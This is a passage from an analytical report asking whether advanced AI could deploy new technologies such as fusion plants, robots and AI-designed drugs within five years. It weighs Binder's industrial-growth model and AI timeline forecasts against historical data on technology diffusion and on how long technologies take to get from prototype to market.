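Here x lists the output of every industry. A is the materials and energy that industries use up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the equipment needed per unit of output. A computer finds the mix of industries that maximizes the growth rate g. In the example, nothing wears out and electricity output E must equal machine output M. All new machines go into expansion, so M = g(M + E), which gives g = 1/2.

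For the real tables, Binder adds the cost of enough robots and computer chips to replace every worker. If factories keep their present hours, the highest possible growth rate is then 0.56 a year, which would double output in about 15 months. If they run day and night, the rate is 0.79, which would double output in under 11 months. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, these results would change little, because robots and chips are a small part of what the economy would have to build.

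The calculation uses only existing production methods, so its growth estimate is conservative. But it also leaves out fusion plants and other speculative technologies, so it shows only how fast robots could build more of what people already know how to build.

### Why energy would take about four years to double

The present economy is far from the mix of production that would give the fastest growth, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on the discussion forum LessWrong, Binder calculates how long shifting to that mix would take.

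The two-industry example can also show the problem. Suppose that 90 of the 100 machines start in power stations and ten in machine works, because 80 of those in power stations supply households. Household electricity use stays constant, and half of all new machines go to each industry.

| Year | Machines in machine works | Machines in power stations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 23 | 103 |
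| 4 | 51 | 131 |
| 6 | 114 | 194 |
| 8 | 256 | 336 |
| 10 | 577 | 657 |

The machine works grow by 50% a year from the start, but electricity output takes 5.7 years to double because there are too few machines for making machines at first. Output doubles again in another 2.5 years, and the doubling time then approaches 1.7 years.

Binder finds the same pattern in a model with 71 industries. Machinery and metal production double within months of full automation, while electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double at present working hours and about two more years to double again. Running everything day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but this assumes that a new factory starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. With average construction delays of about four to six months, the first doubling again takes roughly four years.

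Those delays are short, since most factories now take one to two years to build and large power stations often take longer. Binder's estimate rises to 6.7 years with a delay of one year and 30% of output going into investment.

The model also includes a perfect planner who decides where every machine goes, which no real economy has. Binder's simpler calculation has no planner, and investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate robot economy. If they invested 13%, total output would double in about five years, and even with 0.1%, in about twelve. The doubling time is not very sensitive to the amount invested because the robot economy soon funds most of its own growth.

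Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected that Binder's analyses show such growth to be possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables can show that steel and electricity would allow rapid growth, but not whether anyone will invent the robots or whether governments will let companies use them.

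### When the five years begin

A promise that something will happen within five years usually means five years from today. Amodei, Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder all start counting once AI has reached a certain level. Turning their estimates into dates requires a forecast of when AI will reach that level.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the most aggressive AI timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. For both forecasts, the group assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although it is calling for one.

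Their main evidence is a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends from there, and most of them reached the level of a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

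The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The group's forecast dates have also moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group's best-known scenario, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance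 to the speed-up that METR's figures implied for November. A model that underestimated progress so badly could also overestimate it.

Other forecasters have brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

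| Source | What would happen | When the count starts | Date given for the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | When powerful AI exists | Possibly 2026, perhaps much later |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Tenfold output in a few years | When AI can do top-level mental work | None |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots double in about a year | When robots can do all physical work | None |
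| Binder | Energy output doubles in about 4 years | At full automation | None; mentions 2030 and 2050 as possibilities |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Today | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

Only the last row gives a forecast that starts from today, and it covers AI itself, not power stations or robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe what might follow in *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. Companies convert car factories, and robot production rises toward a million a month. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* judged its pace to be perhaps two to four times slower than that of *AI 2027*, and the authors replied that the two views didn't seem far apart.

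A five-year promise made in December 2026 must be met by December 2031. If AI could do all mental work and robots could do all physical work at the end of 2027, energy output would double by the end of 2031, on Binder's central estimate. If robots took three years longer than AI, it would double by the end of 2034.

A single project could go faster, since one fusion plant would use a tiny part of the economy's output and its builders wouldn't have to wait for the whole economy to double. A five-year promise is more plausible for a first plant than for a fleet, provided AI has also solved the physics and engineering in time.

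### What AI has shown so far

The evidence for rapid invention is strongest in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems produced original proofs that settled long-standing open problems, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. These results leave no reasonable doubt that AI can make major discoveries. But a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and a computer can often check it automatically.

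METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach a full working year in late 2028.

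METR can check the answers to these tasks. Models did much worse on work in the same update that requires more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

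The difference probably comes from training. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in code and mathematics but hard when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. In fusion, AI can test control software in a simulation within minutes, but finding out whether a reactor wall will survive ten years of use takes much longer.

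So the results support the first half of Amodei's argument, that AI can supply scarce talent. They provide little evidence about how well AI can get around slow experiments, and almost none about factories, construction or permits.

### Robots, chips, mines and permits

The most important assumption in these calculations is that robots can do all physical work. Binder argues that such robots would follow soon after AGI, because AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs. He thinks the machinery has long been good enough and only the control was missing. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them.

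Those examples show that machines can do some skilled jobs under expert control, but not that they can do every job in a mine or on a building site cheaply and reliably. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about timing. They expect AI to master mental work first, because data on physical work is expensive to collect, and they think producing millions of robots would take years even with a perfected design.

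Binder replies that automation doesn't have to be complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. This is a good explanation of how more work could get done, but it is less convincing about how quickly a project could finish. If a safety inspection still needs a person, the project has to wait for that person to finish, however many robots are available.

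The supply of advanced chips could also cause delays, since every robot and AI worker needs them and chip plants are slow to build. Binder replied on LessWrong (as djbinder) that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that chip makers could compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his model might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. He accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, though he expects costs to fall quickly.

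The two sides disagree more about raw materials. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* wrote that a new mine typically takes more than ten years to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that companies could build many mines at once. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, the robots could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle than in the one before. This reply works for construction but not for exploration, because a company can't start building a mine before it has found the ore.

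Binder's case is stronger over a longer period. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times larger, but he calculates that an economy running on solar and nuclear power could still double about every two years. These points about long-run growth don't make a particular mine any more likely to open by 2031.

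Even with enough materials, companies would need permission to build. Davidson and Hadshar leave this out by assuming that people cause no delays. Binder expects regulation to slow the robot economy but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed it would become vastly richer than its neighbours, and so "someone would say yes". He may well be right about the world as a whole, but most deployment claims are about a particular place. For example, a robot-built power station in a permissive country would not fulfil a promise to put fusion on the American grid.

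Binder also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for his purposes, because he wants to know whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But the same delay could break a five-year promise. If AI matched top experts at the end of 2027 and companies then took three years to put it to work, only one year would remain to build anything.

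## The view that speed depends on the kind of technology

The third view is that no single timescale fits all technologies, because small, cheap, standardised and short-lived products spread fast, while large, complex, custom-built ones spread slowly. Electric motors took four decades to transform factories. People in almost every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*, a chapter in a 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) that shares its title with the working paper cited earlier. If this view is right, a five-year promise could be reasonable for software but unrealistic for a power station.

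### Why small units have an advantage

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) calls small, cheap, repeatable technologies "granular" and large, indivisible ones "lumpy". A solar panel is granular and a nuclear power station is lumpy. Among the energy technologies compared, those with cheaper units tended to take less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, though unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in that time.

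One reason is learning by repetition. Manufacturers tend to cut costs by a certain percentage each time the number of units they have built doubles. Suppose every doubling cuts the unit cost by 10%, and a country wants ten gigawatts of generating capacity. It could build ten large reactors or 25 million 400-watt solar panels. Going from one reactor to ten takes just over three doublings, which cut the unit cost by about 30%, while going from one panel to 25 million takes almost 25 doublings, which cut it by more than 90%. Wilson and colleagues found that costs also fall by a larger percentage per doubling for smaller units, which would widen the gap.

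Trials are cheaper too. A faulty batch of panels costs a manufacturer some money and sets it back a few weeks, but a faulty reactor design can cost billions and cause a delay of most of a decade. In data on 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuelled plants. It tended to fall with size for solar and wind, because a bigger solar farm is mostly more of the same panels.

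Short-lived products also give buyers more chances to switch. If a product lasts five years, all its owners will need a new one within five years. If power stations last 40 years and nobody scraps them early, only an eighth will need replacing in that time.

Cars are an important exception. They are fairly granular, yet they were the slowest technology to spread in Wilson and colleagues' comparison, because they needed new roads and changed how people organised their lives. Lumpy technologies can also get cheaper by being built bigger. Larger plants accounted for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

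Nuclear power fits the theory least well. Its costs rose with experience, but it still spread where governments backed it. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* reports that nuclear power in France went from prototype to 1% of the market within 20 years, whereas solar power needed more than half a century to reach a material share. The small size of solar panels did little to speed their adoption while they were too expensive for most buyers.

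### What 1,750 growth curves show

The broadest test of this view is by Greene and colleagues, who used a dataset called Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH). They took 5,990 national records covering 130 technologies in 228 countries, including canals, steel, vaccines and podcasts, and fitted a logistic curve to each. They kept a record only if the curve explained at least 95% of its variation and k was between 0 and 1. That left 1,750 records of 112 technologies. (The methods section gives somewhat lower counts, but the paper's tables add up to 1,750.)

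About 70% of the records failed the test, so the median growth duration of 27.5 years applies to technologies that spread along a smooth S-shaped curve and is weak evidence about those that stalled or grew in bursts.

The paper gives the median k for each type of technology. Converted into growth durations, the medians look like this:

| Characteristic | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple: 23 years | Complex: 37 years |
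| Customisation | Standardised: 23 years | Customised: 40 years |
| Main adopters | Individuals: 20 years | Firms: 27 years; both: 37 years |
| Needs a feedstock | No: 26 years | Yes: 37 years |
| Replaces an existing technology | No: 20 years | Yes: 34 years |
| Sector | Digital, energy supply: 17 years | Infrastructure: 55 years |

Cheaper, less material-intensive and shorter-lived technologies also grew faster. Most of this fits the theory, but even the fastest sectors have a median of 17 years, more than three times as long as a five-year promise. Surprisingly, energy supply is as fast as digital technology. The dataset's energy technologies include solar panels, onshore wind and nuclear power, so the category is too broad to support many conclusions about any one of them.

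The groups also overlap heavily. A quarter of the customised technologies had growth durations of 23 years or less, while a quarter of the standardised ones took 40 years or more. The year a technology first came to market explains 27% of the variation in speed, while unit cost, material use and lifetime each explain only 6 or 7% when tested alone.

Country characteristics mattered less. State capacity explained 2% of the variation, and neither research spending nor public attitudes to technology had a significant effect. No combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tested explained more than 32%. Policy, financing and local circumstances may account for some of the rest, but the researchers couldn't measure them across so many technologies.

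Two of the more detailed results cast doubt on whether the theory applies to industrial equipment. When Greene and colleagues looked only at technologies that firms adopt, the advantages of low unit cost, low material use and short life disappeared. Across the whole dataset, the most expensive technologies grew faster than slightly cheaper ones. This may be because only governments and very large companies buy the most expensive equipment, and they can act quickly once they decide to, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

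The type of technology is therefore a poor guide to when a technology will be integrated. It is more useful for identifying promises that would require unprecedented speed. Among the 213 infrastructure records, the shortest growth duration was nearly 11 years.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Growth durations leave out the adoption lag, the time before a technology reaches a country. Few countries recorded the arrival of their first tractor or telephone, so economists have to estimate this lag. The usual method comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008).

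In Comin and Hobijn's model, a technology raises a country's productivity quickly at first, as the first few versions come into use, and each further version then adds less. This makes the curve of the technology's use bend. A country where the curve bends later probably got the technology later. The method can therefore estimate arrival dates that nobody recorded. Comin and Hobijn applied it to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 47 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for only 18%, which supports the view that the kind of technology matters most.

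The WIPO working paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extends this method to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and mobile networks. Its average lag of 41 years hides a wide range:

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
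| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

According to the paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's results. The only technologies in the study from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is between 16 and 17 years, so "after 2000" in the abstract may be a mistake for "after 1950".

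The arrival of new technologies has sped up much more than their use. On average, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, and for cars the figure is 24%. Such gaps can last for decades. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, according to *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013).

Developing economies' 135% score for 4G, which makes mobile networks look like an exception, shows that companies built the networks quickly. It is weak evidence that people in poorer countries use them more, because the underlying data count everyone within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

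### Whether adoption is speeding up

A claim that AI will bring a technology into use within five years sounds more plausible if technologies already spread faster than they used to. Greene and colleagues found that median growth duration fell from 44 years for a technology commercialised in 1743 to 7.2 years for one commercialised in 2011.

The comparison depends on two extreme cases, the oldest and newest technologies in the dataset. Half of the dated records are for technologies commercialised by 1887, and three quarters are for those commercialised by 1936. Across all the dated records, k rises by about 0.002 for each later year of commercialisation. On that trend, a technology from 2011 would have a growth duration of roughly ten years, which is still fast but twice as long as five years.

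Several features of the data exaggerate the speed-up. The simplest is that recent inventions haven't existed long enough to have long lags. The WIPO records for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so the average leaves out any country that gets it in 2030. The average for ships includes more late adopters because ships have had more than two centuries to spread.

The WIPO paper's starting dates are also inconsistent. It counts mobile networks from their commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype. Counting 4G from its first laboratory test would lengthen its lag. The estimated 37-year lag for electric cars may also partly reflect when record-keeping began, because the data start in 2010, exactly 37 years after the prototype.

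Products that are still growing cause a similar problem. Gross and colleagues warn that their threshold for widespread use, 20% of a product's peak, can make recent products seem to spread faster. A product with ten million users today seems to have become widespread when it reached two million, but if it eventually peaks at 50 million, it is only becoming widespread now.

Recent entries are also more often digital goods. Every technology from after 1990 in the WIPO study is a generation of mobile network, and each could build on the one before. Greene and colleagues note that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and radical, perhaps because modern record-keeping also captures minor products. Both old and new records leave out failures, which would distort the trend only if the failure rate had changed or if the records missed more failures in one period than in another.

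Some of the acceleration remains despite these objections. Comin and Hobijn found that it ran throughout the past two centuries and began long before digital technology. In the WIPO data, even without technologies invented after 1990, lags shrink by 0.92% for each later year of invention, which would halve them about every 75 years. *Technological progress at national level* (Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues, 2025) also finds rising speeds across 27 technology datasets, especially in information and communication technology.

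The reason adoption has sped up matters for predictions. In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, Van den Bulte (2000) studied 31 electrical household goods in the United States. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum adoption, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. Rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale explained almost all the differences in speed, and after accounting for them, Van den Bulte found no remaining trend toward faster adoption.

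Greene and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer technologies grew faster even when they held unit cost, material use or lifetime constant. The two results are compatible because those checks didn't account for rising household incomes. If rising incomes drove much of the acceleration, a new technology will not spread quickly just because it is new, and a fusion company can't count on its technology spreading as fast as 4G did.

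Tankwa and colleagues found that technologies often spread more slowly in the countries that adopt them early, while later adopters face less risk and can imitate earlier ones. Any country that deploys a speculative technology by 2031 will be an early adopter, so the technology may spread more slowly there.

### Why replacements arrive sooner but spread more slowly

Studies seem to conflict on whether replacement products spread faster. In Greene and colleagues' data, technologies that replace an existing one grow more slowly than those that do something new. But studies that measure from invention find that replacements reach widespread use sooner. Of the 13 innovations that Gross and colleagues timed, the LCD television was the fastest, at 20 years, and the car was the slowest, at 69. They class the LCD television as a replacement and the car as something new.

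The studies measure different periods. Gross and colleagues' timings include the whole formative phase but stop at 20% of peak use, so they overlap with growth duration only between 10% and 20%.

A replacement has an advantage in the formative phase because its market already exists. People who want a television know what it is for, and broadcasters already make programmes. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) found that, for 15 energy technologies, being able to replace an existing product shortened this phase more than prices or installed capacity. Later, unlike a new kind of product, a replacement has to compete with the product it replaces. Many owners wait for the old product to wear out, and the companies that make it can cut their prices.

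A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a replacement takes 15 years to go from invention to 10% of its ceiling, and a new kind of product takes 30. Each then grows at the median speed for its group in Greene and colleagues' data.

| Years from invention to | Replacement | New kind of product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 15 | 30 |
| 20% of ceiling | 21 | 34 |
| 90% of ceiling | 49 | 50 |

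The replacement is well ahead at 20% but barely ahead at 90%. The household goods Van den Bulte studied fit the same pattern. Radio, television and mobile phones needed large investments in infrastructure, but once they had passed the difficult early stage and reached 5% of households, they spread faster than other products.

A new source of electricity is a replacement, since customers get the same electricity as before. That helps a company sell its first plant, but a fleet of plants has to compete with power stations that may last for decades.

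### Where AI-driven technologies fit

The table below applies these characteristics to five technologies that often appear in promises about AI. The ratings are inferences. None of the studies above measured the spread of AI-designed drugs, humanoid robots or fusion reactors.

| Technology | Unit | Standard or custom | Working life | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Tiny, almost free to copy | Standard | Months between versions | Fast, slower where rules or reorganisation get in the way |
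| AI-designed drugs | Small | Standard | Used up at once | Slow to reach the market, then possibly fast |
| Humanoid robots | Medium | Standard body, custom set-up | Years | Medium |
| Reactors | Very large | Often custom | Decades | Slow |
| Grid equipment | Medium to very large | Often custom | Decades | Slow |

AI software has nearly every advantage on the list. It also runs on the internet and on devices people already own, and the WIPO chapter attributes ChatGPT's rapid spread to this. The chapter contrasts ChatGPT with electric cars and renewable energy, which need charging stations, transmission lines and storage.

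Drugs show that a product's size is a limited guide to how quickly it can come into use. A pill is as granular as a product can be, and doctors can prescribe it without rebuilding anything. But each new drug has to go through its own clinical trials. This slow stage comes before the first sale, so growth curves don't measure it.

Humanoid robots are the hardest to classify. Factories could make them in large numbers and improve each model, which is why Davidson and Hadshar compared them with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. But they are complex machines, and if firms are the main buyers, Greene and colleagues' results give no reason to expect small size to speed their adoption. Cars may be the better comparison if workplaces need new layouts and safety rules before robots can work among people. A robot that fitted into existing buildings and did existing jobs would avoid much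 of that delay.

Reactors are on the slow side in every column. Developers could improve their position by making smaller, standardised reactors in factories, and AI might help with the design. Dugoua and Noailly (2026), in *Diffusion of Clean Technologies*, identify modularity as a driver of falling costs in clean technology. But a developer would have to sell many identical reactors before repetition lowered the cost much, and a company that hasn't finished its first reactor is at the start of that process.

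New grid equipment probably spreads slowly mainly because existing equipment lasts for decades and cautious network companies decide when to replace it. This slow pace also limits faster technologies, because a reactor finished within five years could not supply customers until it was connected to the grid.

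## How long it takes to get from a working prototype to the market

Researchers calculate growth durations from records of sales or use, so the figures leave out the time before a product's first sale. This hardly matters for a phone app, which a small team can turn from a prototype into a product in months. But for a technology that doesn't yet work reliably, that time may be most of the wait, and a five-year deadline can pass before there are any sales or use to measure.

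The three views first disagree about how long this stage will take. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stay slow, Amodei expects AI to shorten it, and on the third view its length depends on the technology. Past cases can't settle what advanced AI will do, but they show how much development would have to speed up.

### From the laboratory to the first sale

Gross and colleagues timed 13 innovations from the first prototype to widespread use (20% of peak use). The median was 32 years overall, 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity, and 27 years for the nine consumer and end-use products, such as televisions and light bulbs.

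They also split each history at first commercial use, and the median for each part was 18 years. (The medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole.)

| Technology | Years from prototype to first commercial use | Years from then to widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| LCD television | 5 | 15 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | 5 | 27 |
| Cash machines and cards | 7 | 15 |
| LED bulb | 10 | 14 by 2016, not yet widespread |
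| Lithium-ion battery | 12 | 15 |
| Mobile phone | 13 | 16 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 18 | 21 |
| Video recorder | 19 | 8 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 22 | 18 |
| Car (US) | 23 | 46 |
| Cathode-ray television | 26 | 18 |
| Gas-fired power, combined cycle (UK) | 26 | 20, including a 15-year legal restriction |
| Solar panels on the grid (Germany) | 37 | 18 |

Only the LCD television and the compact fluorescent bulb went from prototype to market in five years, and both replaced something households already owned. The electricity technologies all took at least 18 years.

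Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded, so these figures show only how long successful technologies took to reach the market. A fair sample would also include prototypes that never reached a customer, and the share that got to market within five years would then be lower than two in 13.

The dates are partly a matter of judgement. Gross and colleagues date the car's arrival on the American market to the Ford Model T of 1908, but Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, date the first regular car sales to 1888. The 37 years for solar power end with the first commercial supply to the German grid, although Bell Laboratories used a silicon panel to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955, a year after it made the first cell. Using the earlier dates for cars and solar power would cut the median time to market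 from 18 years to 12.

The later dates are often the relevant ones, though, because a technology can reach a small market long before it reaches the market a promise is about. Lithium-ion batteries went into consumer products in 1991, 12 years after the prototype. Batteries for electric cars became commercially available only in 2009, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). Similarly, a robot maker could sell a robot for one warehouse task many years before it had a general-purpose robot.

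### The first small markets

A first sale doesn't end the uncertain period. Bento and Wilson measured the formative phase of 16 technologies that supply or use energy, from steam engines to mobile phones. Nobody had agreed on when this phase starts or ends, so they compared several indicators:

- For the start, they considered the first working version, the first use outside a laboratory and the first product sold as a series instead of a one-off.
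- For the end, they considered the year when a technology reached 10% of its eventual total output or 10% of its maximum unit size, the year when the number of manufacturers peaked, the year of the steepest fall in cost, and the year when 2.5% of potential users had adopted it.

They preferred to measure the formative phase from the start of series sales to 2.5% adoption, because they had data on both for almost every technology and both agreed well with the other indicators. By this measure, the phase lasted 22 years on average, or about 18 without stationary steam engines, which took 85.

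The measured length of a technology's formative phase depends heavily on which indicators mark its start and end. Wind power's formative phase lasted 15 years if it began with series production in Denmark in 1977, but 115 years if it began with the first wind turbine in 1887 and ended with the steepest fall in cost. Taking the earliest start and the latest end for every technology raises the average from 22 years to 75.

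The 22 years leave out the time before series sales, but they overlap with the second part of Gross and colleagues' histories, so adding the studies' figures would count some years twice. A study by Agarwal and Bayus, which Bento and Wilson cite, covers both periods for 30 American product innovations. On average, these innovations took 30 years to get from invention to market, and their sales took off 14 years later.

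Only one of Bento and Wilson's 16 technologies, an oil-refining process called fluid catalytic cracking, completed its formative phase within five years. It took four years, but they had no data for it on either of their preferred indicators. Jet aircraft took seven years and nuclear power 13. All three owed much of their speed to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions.

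Some evidence suggests that speed depends on the kind of technology. Products that could readily replace existing ones had formative phases averaging 17 years, compared with 31 for those that needed new infrastructure or habits. But these groups contain only five and six technologies, and the difference is significant only under a lenient statistical test. Unit size made almost no difference to the length of the formative phase, perhaps because the wartime technologies were so large. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases, so the faster spread of recent technologies doesn't imply that their formative phases were shorter too.

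Bento and Wilson warn that trying to save time by building large machines before learning from small ones can backfire. Their examples from the early 1980s include wind turbines that German and Dutch developers enlarged too quickly, and American programmes for synthetic fuels and breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use.

### Three steps in five years

To estimate a prototype's chances of reaching the market, researchers would ideally follow a group of technologies over time, including the ones that stall. The IEA's technology guide comes fairly close to this. The IEA reports that of almost 400 designs and components that were not yet on the market, about 40% have moved up at least one step in maturity since 2020. A step could be from a large prototype to a demonstration, or from a demonstration to commercial availability. Only 3% of the technologies in the guide moved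 up two steps in five years.

The two percentages have different denominators. If the 3% refers to all 640 entries, it is about 19 technologies, or at most 5% of the almost 400 that were not yet on the market. Some entries have been listed for less than five years, so the share among older entries could be somewhat higher.

The IEA doesn't report how many technologies climbed three steps, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A 40% chance over five years is equivalent to a chance of just under 10% a year. Suppose that every technology has a 10% chance of moving up one step each year, regardless of what happened in other years. There are ten ways to choose three years out of five, so the chance of exactly three steps is

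10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081

Adding the tiny chances of four or five steps gives about 0.9%, or less than one in 100. (Multiplying 40% by itself three times gives a more encouraging 6.4%, but that is the chance of moving up at least once in each of three successive five-year periods, which takes 15 years.)

| Steps in five years | Estimate | IEA's count |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | about 40% |
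| At least two | 8% | 3 to 5% |
| At least three | 0.9% | not reported |

The size of a step isn't entirely clear. The IEA's examples are whole stages, which would put a tested concept three steps from the market and a large prototype two. But the agency also raises the TRL of roughly 10% of its entries each year, almost the same rate, so a step may be a single level. Three steps would then lead from TRL 6, a prototype tested outside the laboratory, to TRL 9, a product on the market.

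The estimate assumes that a technology that has just moved up is as likely as any other to move up again the next year. The IEA counted fewer two-step climbs than this assumption predicts, probably because each stage takes a minimum amount of time.

Under the IEA's definitions for large equipment, technology readiness level (TRL) 6 requires around 100 hours of operation at roughly a hundredth of full size. TRL 7 requires around 1,000 hours at a tenth of full size, TRL 8 a full-size unit, and TRL 9 around 10,000 hours of use. A developer at TRL 6 still has to build two machines and run them for about 11,000 hours in total, which takes about 15 months even if nothing breaks down. A five-year schedule leaves less than four years to design, finance and build both machines.

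Finance alone can cause long delays. At an IEA forum in October 2025, developers of four first-of-a-kind projects described a "missing middle", in which a plant costs too much for venture capitalists but is too small and risky for banks. All four needed government support to start construction.

Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low, because a technology with eager buyers and plenty of money may climb repeatedly, while one that nobody is paying for stays where it is. Batteries and the technologies that depend on them, such as electric cars and charging equipment, make up almost half of the entries that reached large-scale use in the past five years. A project with committed customers and strong government backing therefore probably has better odds than the average entry, but even a tenfold advantage would raise its chance of climbing three steps to only about 9%.

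Claims of widespread use are even harder to justify than claims of availability, because only a fifth of the technologies already on the market in 2020 have since moved beyond that stage.

### Whether AI has changed the pace

If AI were shortening this stage, the IEA's guide should eventually show more than 10% of entries moving up each year and more than 3% climbing two steps in five years. An increase in moves from demonstration to market would be especially convincing, because AI could produce many more promising designs without getting any of them built. The increase would also have to be larger in fields where researchers use AI heavily, since extra funding could cause a rise across all fields.

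No such change was visible by the end of 2025. The IEA recorded 50 upgrades that year, the same as in an average year, but because the guide has grown, 50 upgrades now amount to only 8% of its entries. Nearly 40% of the more than 270 specialists the agency surveyed thought that energy innovation was progressing at about the same rate as in 2024. The share who thought it was slowing down too much doubled to 8%.

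This is only weak evidence against a speed-up. Venture capital for energy start-ups fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, so AI may have offset some of the effect of the lost funding. The figures also end before the much more capable AI systems of 2026, and a machine designed with those systems would still need years of construction and testing before it reached the market.

There is better evidence that AI speeds up discovery. The IEA's *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024) describes a study in which researchers from Microsoft and a US government laboratory used AI to screen 32.5 million possible battery materials and found 23 with the right properties. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots that make such materials can process up to 100 times as many samples a day as people can. MIT's materials science department (MIT DMSE, 2025) quotes a journalist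 who says laboratories directed by AI could shorten discovery "from decades to a few years or less".

The IEA considers finding a material by computer less than half of the innovation task, because someone must still build prototypes and factories and find customers. The 18 years that Gross and colleagues give for getting from prototype to market start after much of the discovery is over. Faster discovery would therefore save time mostly before that period, except where a prototype cannot become a product without a better material. A fusion reactor, for example, may need a better material for its walls.

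Mitra Chem, a battery materials start-up, has raised $80 million with a promise to shorten the time from laboratory to production by more than 90%. A 90% cut would reduce the 12 years that lithium-ion batteries took to reach the market to a little over one. The IEA cites this as a promise that attracted investors, not as a measured result.

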